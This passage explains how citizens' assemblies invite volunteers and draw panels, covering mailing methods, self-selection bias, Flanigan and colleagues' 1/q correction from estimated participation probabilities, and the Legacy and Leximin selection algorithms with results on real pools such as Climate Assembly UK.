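British Columbia's organisers began with the 15,800 letters described earlier and eventually sent 23,034, and 1,715 people volunteered, or 7.4 per cent. That was about 11 for each of the 158 seats, but the organisers needed a man and a woman from every electoral district, and the average district had only 22 volunteers. For Ontario's assembly in 2006, 123,489 people identified by computer from the electoral register received a letter, and 7,033 volunteered, or 5.7 per cent.

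### Ways of inviting people

Almost 80 per cent of the assemblies in Gąsiorowska's comparison, published in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*, sent letters to randomly chosen household addresses. They sent between 4,362 and 30,000 letters each, with an average of about 13,000. This method needs only a list of addresses, but small decisions about the mailing can make people's chances of selection unequal.

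Allocating invitation letters by population gives people in districts with larger households a better chance of receiving one. If two districts each have 10,000 residents and get 500 letters, but one has 5,000 households and the other 2,500, a tenth of the households in the first will receive a letter, compared with a fifth in the second. Sending letters in proportion to the number of households avoids this, provided that everyone in the household may register. One assembly accepted only one person from each address, which reduced the chances of people in large households. It also let households choose that person, and Gąsiorowska worries that women, older people and less educated people may lose out when families decide.

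Organisers can draw individuals from a population register. The assemblies in Belgium's German-speaking community did this, under a decree that gives organisers access to municipal registers. Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign group, describes the same method for Germany. But a register leaves out anyone who hasn't registered. DemocracyNext advises using the most complete list available, or several together, and considers voter lists poor on their own.

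The organisers of the French climate convention and a German assembly of 2021 drew telephone numbers instead. Calling lets recruiters answer questions on the spot. But someone with a landline and two mobiles is easier to reach than someone with one phone, and organisers can't easily correct for this because they don't know who has which numbers. Where no list exists, recruiters can go from door to door. At local level they can also visit people who have not answered their letter and ask what they would need to take part. DemocracyNext calls this "tried and tested" but says it takes a lot of time and staff.

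Some selections in Gąsiorowska's comparison were not close to random. Łódź in Poland put out an open call, so anyone eligible could apply, and an interest group could have urged all its members to do so. In Ireland, France and Scotland, pollsters contacted people and gave seats to those who were willing and fitted the quotas. This method is random only if pollsters contact people in random order. Otherwise, the people they reach first have an advantage.

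Gąsiorowska scored each of the 29 assemblies on randomness, representation and equal chances. Twenty-one got full marks for randomness, and five disclosed too little to judge. Only 15 got full marks for equal chances, while seven disclosed too little. All 21 assemblies with sufficient data got full marks for representation, but an assembly could pass even if its panel didn't match the population's proportions, as long as this was because too few people from some group volunteered or because members dropped out. The scores for equal chances are more informative, since they show that a panel can appear representative even though some people had a much better chance of joining it than others.

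### Who accepts

Lisbon's citizens' assembly was chosen without quotas. Its members, much like elected officials, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)*. Quotas on occupation and education would have corrected that.

Panels that meet demographic quotas can still differ from the population in political engagement and opinion, as an Austrian case suggests. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn funded the Good Council for Redistribution, which spent six weekends discussing wealth inequality and deciding how to give away €25 million of her money. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected residents and used an algorithm to draw 50 members who matched the population demographically. For *The Good Council* (2025), Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues surveyed the members, the volunteers who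 weren't selected and a separate sample of the population. They found that even before the council met, volunteers were more politically engaged than the public and more in favour of redistribution. The discussions therefore can't explain the difference, a possibility that remained open for the French convention.

The council paid its members and provided childcare and interpreters. These measures may well have brought in people who could not otherwise have come, but their effect cannot be estimated because the experiment did not compare invitations with and without them. They did not remove the political skew. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, adds that public authorities would find it hard to justify similar payments. The topic was also unusual, since people who dislike redistribution had a reason to ignore a letter about giving away an heiress's fortune. A panel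 on bus routes might attract a less one-sided group, though its members would probably still be more interested in politics than the general public.

Talukder and Paulis argue in *Reconsidering Diversity* that recruitment should take political interest into account. A quota on political interest would be difficult to set for the same reason as a quota on opinions, because organisers would need a survey of how interested the public is. Surveys also rely on volunteers, and people who are bored by politics may decline to take part in a survey as well as a panel.

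The wording of the invitation is easier to change. In *Representative Personalities*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) sent 14,999 Austrians one of three randomly assigned letters inviting them to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic. The standard letter asked for people's ideas, the second stressed their experiences and problems, and the third said that the assembly wanted to hear different views, including those of people who had rarely been heard. The third letter brought in the most applicants, as Bechtold and colleagues had predicted, because it made taking part sound less demanding.

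They also measured locus of control, which is how far people believe their own actions shape what happens to them. Members scored higher than a sample of the population whichever letter they had received, although the third letter narrowed the gap. Someone who thinks nothing they do makes a difference has little reason to give up a Saturday. No census records locus of control, so no quota could easily correct for it, and a panel full of people who feel in control of their lives might underestimate how hard others would find it to appeal against an official decision.

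Practical guides agree on several other measures, based mostly on experience. FIDE's *Including the underrepresented* lists lack of time and feeling unprepared among the reasons people stay away, and recommends working with organisations that already know the groups concerned. DemocracyNext advises having the most senior person possible sign the letter, showing the deadline on the envelope, and running a hotline for questions. It believes people take part mainly because of a public commitment to act on the recommendations. It warns against giving seats to people outside the lottery, because they may feel they are there only to speak for their group. *Citizens' Participation Using Sortition* tells organisers to expect follow-up work, because "the first draw is rarely enough".

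### Representation without quotas

Quotas have trouble with combined groups because organisers must name each group in advance. Ebadian and Micha's Fair Greedy Capture, from the previous section, instead groups people by how similar they are and takes members from each cluster. It can pick up a large cluster of, say, young rural women without a university education even if nobody has thought of them as a group. Everyone still has an equal chance of a seat. In the worst case that the guarantee allows, a group could use its share of the seats to bring its members six times closer to their representatives. But in Ebadian and Micha's tests with panels of 40, the largest improvement open to any group averaged less than 1.6 times in American survey data and less than 1.25 times in British data.

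The guarantee concerns overall similarity, so a panel can meet it and still badly misrepresent the population on a single feature. Ebadian and Micha acknowledge that an all-male panel from a population that is half female could satisfy the core, their standard of proportional representation. If sex is one of ten equally important features, a woman may be more similar to a man of her own age, job and region than to most other women. Ebadian and Micha suggest setting a quota of at least one member from each cluster and adding ordinary quotas on features such as sex.

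Someone must also decide how much each feature counts towards similarity. Ebadian and Micha drew the weights at random in their tests, but machine learning could estimate them from people's judgments. Kalayci and colleagues fitted eight weights to the choices in their first survey. For the general-purpose assembly, the weighted distance correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of the choices of people left out of the fitting, while counting matching features predicted 66.6 per cent. However, no single distance can fully capture these choices, because a distance is the same in both directions. People who were very concerned about the climate strongly preferred equally concerned candidates to less concerned ones, but fairly concerned people did not mind a candidate who was more concerned than they were.

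The larger obstacle is that the method draws people directly from the population and assumes they will serve, as *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) observes. Everyone has an equal chance of being drawn, but they have an equal chance of serving only if everyone accepts. If organisers replaced each person who declined with someone from the same cluster, the panel would keep its mix of recorded features, but the seats would go to people who were willing to serve. Two neighbours of the same age and education can still disagree about climate change, and the more worried one is probably more likely to accept.

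With Ebadian and Micha's translation into quotas, organisers can draw a panel from a pool of volunteers if they know enough about the population to construct the clusters. But every cluster then needs at least one volunteer. On a 100-seat panel, a cluster contains about 1 per cent of the population. If each person invited from a cluster has a 0.5 per cent chance of volunteering, the chance of getting no volunteers from that cluster is about 61 per cent with a mailing of 10,000 and about 22 per cent with a mailing of 30,000.

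## Estimating who volunteers, and correcting for it

A larger mailing doesn't make the pool of volunteers less skewed. If organisers knew how likely each volunteer had been to say yes, they could correct for the skew when drawing the panel by giving the least likely volunteers the best chance of a seat. In 2020 Flanigan and colleagues showed how to estimate these participation probabilities with machine learning. They also proved that everyone in the population has nearly the same chance of reaching the panel if the estimates are right and the mailing is large enough.

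### Giving reluctant groups better odds

Suppose organisers invite 10,000 people, half of them graduates, to fill a panel of 40. Graduates volunteer at a rate of 6 per cent and non-graduates at 2 per cent, so the pool contains 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates. A plain random draw would, on average, give graduates 30 seats and non-graduates 10.

Flanigan and colleagues instead make each volunteer's selection probability proportional to 1/q, where q is the volunteer's participation probability. The selection probabilities must add up to k, the number of seats, which gives this rule:

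selection probability = k × (1/q) ÷ (the sum of 1/q over the whole pool)

The quantity 1/q is the number of invited people each volunteer represents. A non-graduate volunteer represents 50 people, herself and 49 who declined, and a graduate represents about 16.7. Across the pool these numbers add up to 10,000, the number of people the organisers invited. A non-graduate's selection probability is therefore 40 × 50 ÷ 10,000, or one in five, and a graduate's is one in 15.

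| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Volunteers | 300 | 100 |
| Average seats, plain draw | 30 | 10 |
| Average seats, corrected draw | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a seat once invited, plain draw | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a seat once invited, corrected draw | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Since everyone was equally likely to get a letter, the equal chances in the bottom row mean that end-to-end probabilities are equal too.

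A quota of 20 seats for each group would have had the same result without any estimation. The correction improves on quotas for people with several features that make them less likely to volunteer, such as a young person from a rural area who left school early. Separate quotas for each feature don't protect such combinations, but the 1/q rule sets each person's chances directly.

### Learning only from people who said yes

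Organisers have the features of people who accepted an invitation but not of those who declined, so predicting who volunteers is not a routine machine-learning task. Flanigan and colleagues therefore used respondents to a general population survey as a comparison group. Nobody asked these respondents whether they would join an assembly, so they are unlabelled, and a few would have said yes. Statisticians call such a group "contaminated controls".

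With a single feature, the method is simple arithmetic. In the example, 400 of 10,000 people volunteered, or 4 per cent. Graduates make up 75 per cent of the pool but 50 per cent of the survey, so they must have volunteered at a rate of 6 per cent, 1.5 times the overall rate. Non-graduates make up 25 per cent of the pool and 50 per cent of the survey, so their rate was 2 per cent, half the overall rate.

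This stops working when there are many features, because there are too few people in each combination. The six features in the British climate data produce 1,152 combinations, and the pool had about 1,700 people. Flanigan and colleagues therefore assume a simple structure:

q = b₀ × (one factor for each feature)

The model treats volunteering as a series of coin tosses. Everyone tosses a first coin, which comes up heads with probability b₀, then one coin for each feature, whose chance of heads depends on the person's age group, education and so on. A person volunteers only if every coin comes up heads. In the example, b₀ could be 6 per cent, and the education coin's chance of heads could be 1 for graduates and a third for non-graduates. If the age coin's chance of heads were a half for people under 30, a young non-graduate would volunteer with a probability of 1 per cent. The model assumes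 that being under 30 halves participation among graduates and non-graduates alike. This may be false, but the assumption that features act independently reduces the 1,152 unknown rates to 26 numbers.

The fitting works as if the records from the pool and the survey had been shuffled into one pile. If a record's features imply a participation probability of q, the chance that it came from the pool is q/(q + c), where c is the overall participation rate multiplied by the size of the survey and divided by the size of the pool. In the British data c was about 0.032, so a record with an average q had a 47 per cent chance of coming from the pool, and a record with a q of 0.78 per cent had a chance of about 20 per cent. The best factors are the ones that make the true origins of all the records most probable.

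Flanigan and colleagues work with the logarithms of the factors, so the search for the best factors cannot get stuck at values that beat everything nearby but are not the best overall. The logarithm of q is then a sum, s, of a baseline and one term per feature. Each pool record adds s − log(c + eˢ) to the score, and each survey record adds −log(c + eˢ) and a constant. The term s is a straight line and the curve −log(c + eˢ) bends downwards everywhere, so the total score is concave and any peak is the highest. Fitting the British data took 46 seconds on a laptop. A logistic model, the usual choice for predicting a yes or a no, would have needed more complicated methods.

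### The test on Climate Assembly UK

Flanigan and colleagues tested the method on the pool for Climate Assembly UK. They took their comparison group of 1,915 people from the 2016 European Social Survey, and left out 12 volunteers who gave their gender as "other" because the survey had no such category. That left 1,715 volunteers for the 110 seats and, with about 60,000 people invited, a mean participation probability of 2.9 per cent. (Counting the 30,000 households instead of people would have doubled every estimate, but the error would have cancelled out in the selection rule.)

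The lowest estimated probability of volunteering for anyone in the pool was 0.78 per cent, and the baseline b₀, the highest value the model allows, was 8.8 per cent. Education had the strongest effect. Under the 1/q rule, selection probabilities ranged from about 2 per cent for the kinds of people most likely to volunteer to about 24 per cent for those least likely to, compared with 6.4 per cent for everyone in a plain draw.

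To check the estimates, Flanigan and colleagues applied them to the survey respondents and calculated the pool that would have resulted. This pool looked almost identical to the real one on every feature. However, the estimates came from the same two datasets, so the check could detect a badly fitting model but couldn't show how well the model predicts the behaviour of new people.

A second step turns the selection probabilities into a panel. It treats each probability as a fraction of a seat, then shifts fractions between volunteers until everyone has either a whole seat or none. Each group's total stays fixed until very few of its members still hold fractions, and can then change by no more than the number of features, which was six. Randomising the shifts ensures that each volunteer gets a seat with the intended probability. In the British test, every group's average number of seats was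 within one seat of its proportional share. On individual panels, 18 of the 25 groups were always within three seats of their share and the rest within five, though organisers usually set tighter quotas.

End-to-end probabilities depend on all the pools that might have formed, so we can't tell from one pool whether they are equal. Flanigan and colleagues therefore built a synthetic population of 60 million by copying the survey respondents, assumed that the estimated participation probabilities were the true ones, and simulated 100,000 mailings. With the 1/q rule, everyone's end-to-end probability was close to the ideal of one in 545,000.

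They repeated the simulation with the Sortition Foundation's older greedy algorithm, using the whole numbers just above and below each group's proportional share as quotas. End-to-end probabilities ranged from less than 0.5 to 1.3 times the ideal. The algorithm didn't sufficiently raise the chances of people with several features linked to not volunteering, and it lowered the chances of people with several features linked to volunteering so much that they also ended up below the ideal. Looser quotas would not have helped, because they make the greedy draw more like a plain one, in which the end-to-end probability is proportional to q.

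Real pools can produce larger gaps. In their 2021 study of ten assemblies, Flanigan and colleagues found that the older algorithm typically gave the least favoured volunteer less than a hundredth of the average selection probability. To offset this, people like that volunteer would have to accept invitations more than 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average acceptance rate is 2 to 5 per cent.

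The simulation is good evidence that the 1/q rule works when the participation probabilities are right, but it doesn't test whether they are right, because the synthetic population behaved exactly as the model assumed.

The method needs a mailing large enough to produce at least one volunteer per seat, on average, even if everyone were as reluctant as the most reluctant person. This ratio is the number of people invited, multiplied by the lowest participation probability and divided by the number of seats. In Britain it was about 4.25. If it falls below one, the rule would require selection probabilities above 100 per cent for the most reluctant volunteers. In the simulations, end-to-end probabilities came close to equal once the mailing reached about 15,000 people, a quarter of the real number, which is roughly where the ratio passes one.

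### Traits that nobody recorded

Suppose that half of all non-graduates in the example trust the government and half do not. Trusting non-graduates volunteer at 3 per cent and distrustful ones at 1 per cent, so the average is still 2 per cent. Of the 5,000 non-graduates who receive letters, 100 volunteer, of whom 75 are trusting and 25 distrustful. If the organisers have recorded only education, every non-graduate volunteer has the same estimated q of 2 per cent and the same one in five chance of a seat. The 20 seats for non-graduates then split 15 to 5 on average, although non-graduates as a whole are evenly divided.

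A trusting non-graduate who receives a letter has a 0.6 per cent chance of joining the panel, while a distrustful one has a 0.2 per cent chance. Graduates and non-graduates had these same unequal chances before the correction. No correction based on education can fix this disparity, because the two kinds of non-graduate have identical records. Sending more letters wouldn't help either, since the new volunteers would also split three to one. If the registration form and the survey had both asked about trust, the rule would have given the distrustful volunteers three times the selection probability of the trusting ones, and each group would have received ten seats.

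Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023) state in *Mini-Public Selection* that a draw may be able to represent a group whose membership nobody recorded if, among people with the same recorded features, members of the group are as likely to volunteer as anyone else. This condition could well hold for Bruce Springsteen fans, one of their examples. It fails for people who don't read their post, because their probability of participating is close to zero when invitations come by letter.

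The known reasons for declining suggest that this correction often fails for politically important traits. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, cite the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, who found six kinds of explanation among people who had turned down an invitation, including dislike of public meetings, lack of confidence in their political abilities, alienation from politics and doubt that the assembly would change anything. Age and education are only loose proxies for these attitudes.

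Flanigan and colleagues left concern about climate change out of their main test, although it was one of the organisers' seven selection criteria. The pool had only four "not at all concerned" members, while the survey implied 6.5 seats for this group. Only about one in 900 of the unconcerned people invited had volunteered, compared with one in 35 overall. Without the climate criterion, even if all four had the highest selection probability in the pool, about 24 per cent, they would have filled only about one seat on average.

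Adding the feature to the model caused a different problem, because the four volunteers would each have needed a selection probability of about 160 per cent to get their 6.5 seats. In simulated mailings of the real size, pools that met the method's conditions were so rare that nobody had a measurable chance of a seat. The method equalised everyone's chances when the simulation invited 600,000 people, ten times as many. The greedy algorithm found a valid panel within 100 attempts in only 160 of 1,000 simulated pools, and 754 of the pools had too few unconcerned people to meet the quota.

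The new feature also changed the estimates for other people. The baseline rose from 8.8 to 24.3 per cent, and nearly 7 per cent of the pool now had participation probabilities above 15 per cent, which had been impossible in the first model. So a volunteer's corrected chance depends heavily on which questions the organisers ask.

The real organisers compromised by giving milder sceptics the seats that the firmest sceptics had left empty. According to Climate Assembly UK, the 110 people selected included three who were "not at all concerned" and 16 who were "not very concerned", about three more in total than the two groups' combined proportional share. This kept sceptics on the panel, although someone who is a little worried about climate change may argue quite differently from someone who isn't worried at all.

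### How this differs from weighting a survey

Pollsters have the same problem and usually correct for it after collecting the answers. A pollster who surveyed the 400 people in the example would keep all of them and count each non-graduate's answer three times as heavily as each graduate's. The simplest methods choose weights that make the sample match known population totals. Estimating each person's probability of participating allows finer adjustments. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) estimates these probabilities for self-selected survey samples, using a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Like the method of Flanigan and colleagues, it relies on the assumption that everyone in the population had some chance of entering the sample.

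The correction has to come before the panel's discussion. Each member has one vote, and Spada and Peixoto argue that weighting those votes would require a fundamental change in what people regard as legitimate decision-making. They note that Brazilian cities that weighted participatory budgeting in favour of excluded groups are phasing the practice out. Reweighting votes also couldn't add the arguments that absent people would have made. The 1/q rule therefore adjusts who gets a seat and leaves the votes equal.

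The timing makes mistakes harder to fix for a panel than for a poll. A pollster who discovers that the population figures were wrong can recalculate the weights in an afternoon, but an organiser who discovers this after four weekends of hearings cannot go back and seat different people. Pollsters also keep every response, whereas the panel in the example uses only 40 of its 400 volunteers. Neither method corrects for traits that nobody measured.

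### Errors in the survey and the mailing

The correction depends on how accurately the survey represents the population. Suppose that non-graduates make up half the population but only 40 per cent of survey respondents, because they are also less willing to answer surveys. The method would then estimate their participation probability at 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, and the graduates' at 5 per cent instead of 6. The corrected draw would give non-graduates 16 seats and graduates 24, the same 40:60 split as in the survey. People who avoid both surveys and assemblies would be missing from both the pool and the survey data, so the method could not correct for their absence.

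The European Social Survey provides weights that correct for some of this, and Flanigan and colleagues used them, but those weights also rely on recorded characteristics. For climate concern, their figure can be compared with the one the organisers used, from an Ipsos MORI poll in July 2019. In that poll, 5.1 per cent of people were not at all concerned, which equals 5.6 seats out of 110, about one fewer than the 6.5 seats implied by the 2016 survey. Opinion may have shifted in three years, or the surveys may have measured it differently. One seat is a small discrepancy on a panel of 110, but it is about a sixth of this group's representation.

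The mailing was also less uniform than the method assumes. According to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, the organisers sent 80 per cent of the letters to addresses drawn from the whole country and 20 per cent to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. If those areas contained a fifth of all addresses, a household there was 2.25 times as likely to get a letter as one elsewhere.

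Flanigan and colleagues point out that their method can correct for unequal invitations, because comparing the pool with the survey measures the combined effect of who got a letter and who accepted. A group that received too few letters therefore gets a lower estimated q and a higher chance of being drawn. But this works only for recorded features, and neighbourhood deprivation was not among them. Two people with the same age, education and region would have had the same selection probability even if one was more than twice as likely to get a letter. The organisers sent extra letters to deprived areas to cancel out a lower response rate there, and this may have worked, but the model cannot be used to check.

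### Explaining the odds to the public

A quota is easy to explain and check, since anyone can look up the share of women in the census and count the women on the panel. If a volunteer is told that her selection probability is 3 per cent because her estimated participation probability is 6 per cent, she can check very little and would have to trust the survey, the coin-toss model and the fitting procedure. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this may be opaque to most people.

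They also expect people to be uncomfortable with lowering someone's odds because of who they are. In the British estimates, people from ethnic minorities volunteered at a higher rate than white people with otherwise similar features, so the correction would give them a lower chance of selection. Quotas also lower the odds for people from groups with too many volunteers, but without assigning each person a number.

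Flanigan and colleagues note that the correction cannot give a willing person a lower chance of a seat than if everyone had been willing. In the example, if all 10,000 people invited had volunteered, each would have had a 0.4 per cent chance. A graduate who was always going to accept has a lower chance than a non-graduate, but it is still one in 15, or 6.7 per cent, because so many other people declined.

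### Use since 2020

There seems to be no published case of an assembly using learned participation probabilities to draw its panel. In their 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues called the assumptions of their earlier model "incompatible with current practice". Its replacement, Leximin, evens out selection chances only within the pool, so it requires no survey or estimates of who volunteers. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used Leximin for more than 40 panels.

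Most later research has kept the newer goal. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) report that algorithms of this kind are widely used, and cite the 2020 paper as work with a different aim. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes pools as highly self-selected in demographics and ideology, but still treats equal chances among pool members as "a core normative principle of sortition". *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) deals with an earlier stage, choosing which municipalities to contact when inviting people.

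Organisers could combine the two approaches. One of de Azevedo and Gölz's algorithms takes target selection probabilities from the organisers, then draws as randomly as the quotas and those targets allow. The organisers could base the targets on 1/q, provided that some lottery over panels meeting the quotas can achieve them. This would remove one drawback of the 2020 method, its loose control over the number of seats each group gets, but it would not correct errors in the estimates.

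The closest later use of machine learning is to predict who will leave a panel. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) estimates dropout probabilities from the records of past assemblies and uses them to choose replacements. Predicting dropout is easier than predicting who volunteers, because organisers know the features of both the members who stayed and those who left.

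Organisers could get similar data on volunteering where they invite people from a population register, as in Germany and German-speaking Belgium. Registers generally list age, sex and address, so organisers would know these details for everyone they invited, including those who declined. They could fit the model to the pool and a survey, as Flanigan and colleagues did, then compare its predictions with the actual acceptance rate in each group. This would directly test the estimates for those three features, but not for education or trust in government, which registers rarely record.

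## Drawing the panel so that chances are as equal as possible

Organisers who cannot estimate how willing each person was to volunteer can still treat those who did volunteer as equally as possible. They have n volunteers, k seats and a set of quotas, and a valid panel is any group of k volunteers that meets every quota. Any selection algorithm amounts to a lottery over valid panels, and a volunteer's selection probability is the total probability of the panels that include them. In 2021 Flanigan and colleagues set out to find the lottery that makes these probabilities as equal as the quotas permit.

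The selection probabilities always add up to k, so raising one volunteer's chance means lowering someone else's. Without quotas, everyone could have a chance of k/n, but quotas usually rule this out. In a 2023 policy brief, Flanigan and colleagues imagine drawing a panel of 100 from a pool of 1,000 in which only 5 per cent are "not very concerned" about climate change, with quotas that reserve 16 to 20 seats for this group. Those 50 volunteers must have an average chance of at least 32 per cent. The other 950 share at most 84 seats, so their average chance is at most 8.8 per cent.

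### Why finding a valid panel is hard

The number of ways to choose 110 people from Climate Assembly UK's 1,727 volunteers has 177 digits, so no computer could check them all. No known shortcut always works, either. Swapping a man for a woman to meet the quota on sex may remove the panel's last Londoner, and replacing the Londoner may upset the quota on age.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that panel selection is hard by showing that it contains a well-known puzzle. The player gets a collection of objects and a list of triples of those objects, and must pick triples so that every object appears exactly once. If each triple is a volunteer and each object is a feature that exactly one panel member must have, a valid panel is a solution to the puzzle. A method that always solved this puzzle quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe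 that no such method exists. Problems at least this hard are called NP-hard. De Azevedo and Gölz note that panel selection is NP-hard even with only three features, if each can take many values.

The proof concerns the worst cases, and real pools are usually easier. Flanigan and colleagues use integer programming, a standard technique for problems in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each volunteer i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if that person is on the panel and 0 otherwise. The software looks for values that satisfy two kinds of condition:

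x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = k

lower quota ≤ sum of xᵢ over everyone with the feature ≤ upper quota, for each feature

Organisers can add other conditions, such as a rule that no two members may come from the same household. The software can also determine when no valid panel exists, and the 2021 implementation then suggests the smallest change to the quotas that would make one possible. Older algorithms would keep restarting until someone stopped them.

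### Filling the seats one at a time

Legacy is Flanigan and colleagues' name for the greedy algorithm that the Sortition Foundation used before it switched to Leximin. Before filling each seat, it calculates how urgently the panel needs each feature:

need = (lower quota − members already chosen with the feature) ÷ (volunteers left with the feature)

Legacy then picks someone at random from the remaining volunteers who have the most urgently needed feature. Once a feature reaches its upper quota, the algorithm removes everyone else with that feature from the pool.

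With enough restarts, this usually produces a valid panel, but the procedure doesn't control the volunteers' chances of selection. Flanigan and colleagues construct an example with 200 seats and quotas of at least 99 each for women, men, liberals and conservatives. The pool has 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman. Organisers could give everyone exactly a 10 per cent chance by drawing 100 women and 100 men at random, which would always meet the quotas.

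Under Legacy, the conservative woman has almost no chance. There are 999 liberals and 1,000 women, so the need for liberals is always slightly greater than the need for women. The need for men is also slightly greater than the need for conservatives. The algorithm therefore fills the first 198 seats by alternately drawing a liberal and a man, and she is neither. Her chance of getting one of the last two seats is at most 0.2 per cent and may be zero, depending on how the software breaks ties.

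Real pools have a less extreme version of the same problem. Legacy mostly draws people who have a scarce feature, so it rarely picks someone whose features are all common among volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues studied ten pools, and in all of them, people with more overrepresented features tended to have a lower chance of being picked.

Other organisations had similar methods. MASS LBP, a Canadian company that runs assemblies, used one bin of labelled balls for each feature, with the labels in the right proportions. Its staff drew a ball from every bin, then looked for a volunteer with that exact combination of features. Often no volunteer matched, and they had to draw again or undo earlier choices.

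### How Leximin works

Leximin chooses the whole lottery before drawing anyone. It first raises the smallest selection probability as far as possible, in four steps.

1. Find a few valid panels by integer programming.
2. Find the fairest lottery over these panels alone, which means choosing their probabilities so that the least likely volunteer has the best possible chance.
3. Look for a valid panel that would improve this lottery. The calculation in step 2 also gives each volunteer a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Only volunteers with the lowest chance can have a positive weight, and the weight reflects how far that person is holding the minimum down. Integer programming finds the valid panel whose members have the largest total weight.
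4. If that total is larger than the total for the panels already in use, add the new panel and go back to step 2. If not, stop.

This technique is called column generation because each panel is a column in the table of numbers that describes the problem, and the algorithm generates columns only as needed.

The algorithm can stop without having looked at most panels because it can use the weights to prove that no better lottery exists. Suppose that no valid panel has a total weight above 0.25. In any lottery, the weighted average of the volunteers' chances equals the average total weight of the panel drawn, so it cannot exceed 0.25. The smallest chance cannot exceed the weighted average, so no lottery can give every volunteer a chance above 0.25. When the algorithm stops, the smallest chance in its own lottery is 0.25.

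Leximin then moves on to the next smallest probability. Volunteers with a positive weight cannot have a better chance in any lottery that achieves the best minimum, so the algorithm fixes their chances. It repeats the four steps for everyone else, fixing more people's chances each time. When it has fixed everyone's chances, it draws one panel from the finished lottery.

Leximin gives volunteers with identical features identical chances, and it gives anyone who belongs to at least one valid panel a chance of at least 1/n. The second guarantee holds because the organisers could achieve this minimum by picking such a person at random and then seating a valid panel that includes them, and Leximin's minimum is at least as high as that of any other lottery. For Climate Assembly UK, the guarantee is weak because 1/n is only about 0.06 per cent, but Legacy does not meet it.

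### An example with seven volunteers

Suppose that Ada, Bea and Cat are women with degrees, Dan and Eli are men without degrees, Fay is a woman without a degree, and Gus is a man with one. A panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. Only seven of the 21 possible pairs are valid. Ada, Bea and Cat can each serve with Dan or Eli, which makes six pairs, and Fay can serve only with Gus.

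Suppose Leximin starts with three panels: Ada and Dan, Bea and Eli, and Cat and Dan. Fay and Gus are on none of them, so the smallest chance of selection is zero whatever probabilities the panels are given. Leximin therefore gives all the weight to Fay and Gus, and adds the panel that contains them both.

The fairest lottery over these four panels gives each panel a probability of 1/4. Dan is on two of them, so his chance is 1/2, while everyone else's is 1/4. No lottery can raise the minimum above 1/4, because every valid panel includes exactly one of the four women and their chances therefore add up to 1. Putting a weight of 1/4 on each woman gives every valid panel a total weight of 1/4, so the search finds no panel with a higher total.

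The four women's chances are now fixed at 1/4 each. Gus's chance is also fixed at 1/4, because he can serve only with Fay. Dan and Eli share the remaining 3/4 chance of filling the man's seat. Leximin can split it evenly between them only by adding another panel, such as Cat and Eli.

| Panel | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ada and Dan | 1/4 |
| Bea and Eli | 1/4 |
| Cat and Dan | 1/8 |
| Cat and Eli | 1/8 |
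| Fay and Gus | 1/4 |

Fay, Gus and the women with degrees each have a chance of 1/4, and the men without degrees each have a chance of 3/8. If the chances were equal, everyone's would be 2/7, or about 29 per cent, but the quotas make that impossible.

Legacy does almost as well here. At the start, men and people without degrees are equally scarce, with three of each. Each group consists of Dan, Eli and either Fay or Gus, and drawing Fay or Gus first leads to a panel of both. So Dan, Eli, Fay and Gus each have a chance of 1/3, and the women with degrees each have 2/9, or 22 per cent. With only two features, Legacy has few ways to exclude anyone.

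### Why a small set of panels is enough

Flanigan and colleagues prove that the fairest lottery never needs to include more than n + 1 valid panels, which is 1,728 for Climate Assembly UK. Leximin would be unusable if the lottery had to include every valid panel.

The proof treats the n selection probabilities as a point in n-dimensional space. Each panel is also a point, with a 1 for every member and a 0 for everyone else. A lottery's selection probabilities are a weighted average of the points for its panels. According to Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of those points. In two dimensions, for example, any point in a polygon also lies in a triangle formed by three of the polygon's corners. So some lottery over at most n + 1 panels gives each volunteer exactly the same chance of selection as the fairest lottery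 does.

The algorithm may generate more panels than this before it finishes. When Kalayci and colleagues ran Leximin on their 1,151 survey respondents, it returned 3,453 panels for each set of quotas, including any with a probability of zero.

The theorem holds because Leximin's definition of fairness depends only on each person's chance of being selected, not on who serves with whom. In the example, Ada never serves with Eli, although they would make a valid panel. De Azevedo and Gölz found that panels from column generation also tend to be less diverse than those from other algorithms.

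### Results on real pools

Flanigan and colleagues compared the two algorithms on ten pools from six organisations in Europe and North America, for panels of between 20 and 170 people. Leximin calculates every volunteer's chance exactly. They had to estimate the chances under Legacy by running it 10,000 times on each pool. They then took the volunteer chosen least often, ran Legacy another 10,000 times, and calculated an upper limit on that person's chance with 99 per cent confidence. A limit of 0.03 per cent means that the person did not get a seat in any of the second 10,000 runs.

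| Pool | Volunteers | Seats | Equal chance (k/n) | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin | Leximin's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Assembly UK | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
| Of By For (United States) | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |
| MASS LBP (Canada) | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |

Across the ten pools, the lowest chance Leximin gave any member was between 26 and 65 per cent of k/n, with a median of 49 per cent. Legacy gave at least one member a chance close to zero in every pool except MASS LBP's, where the quotas ruled out relatively few panels. On a 2017 laptop, Leximin took a minute or less for seven of the pools. The largest took an hour, which is no obstacle when organisers spend weeks recruiting the pool.

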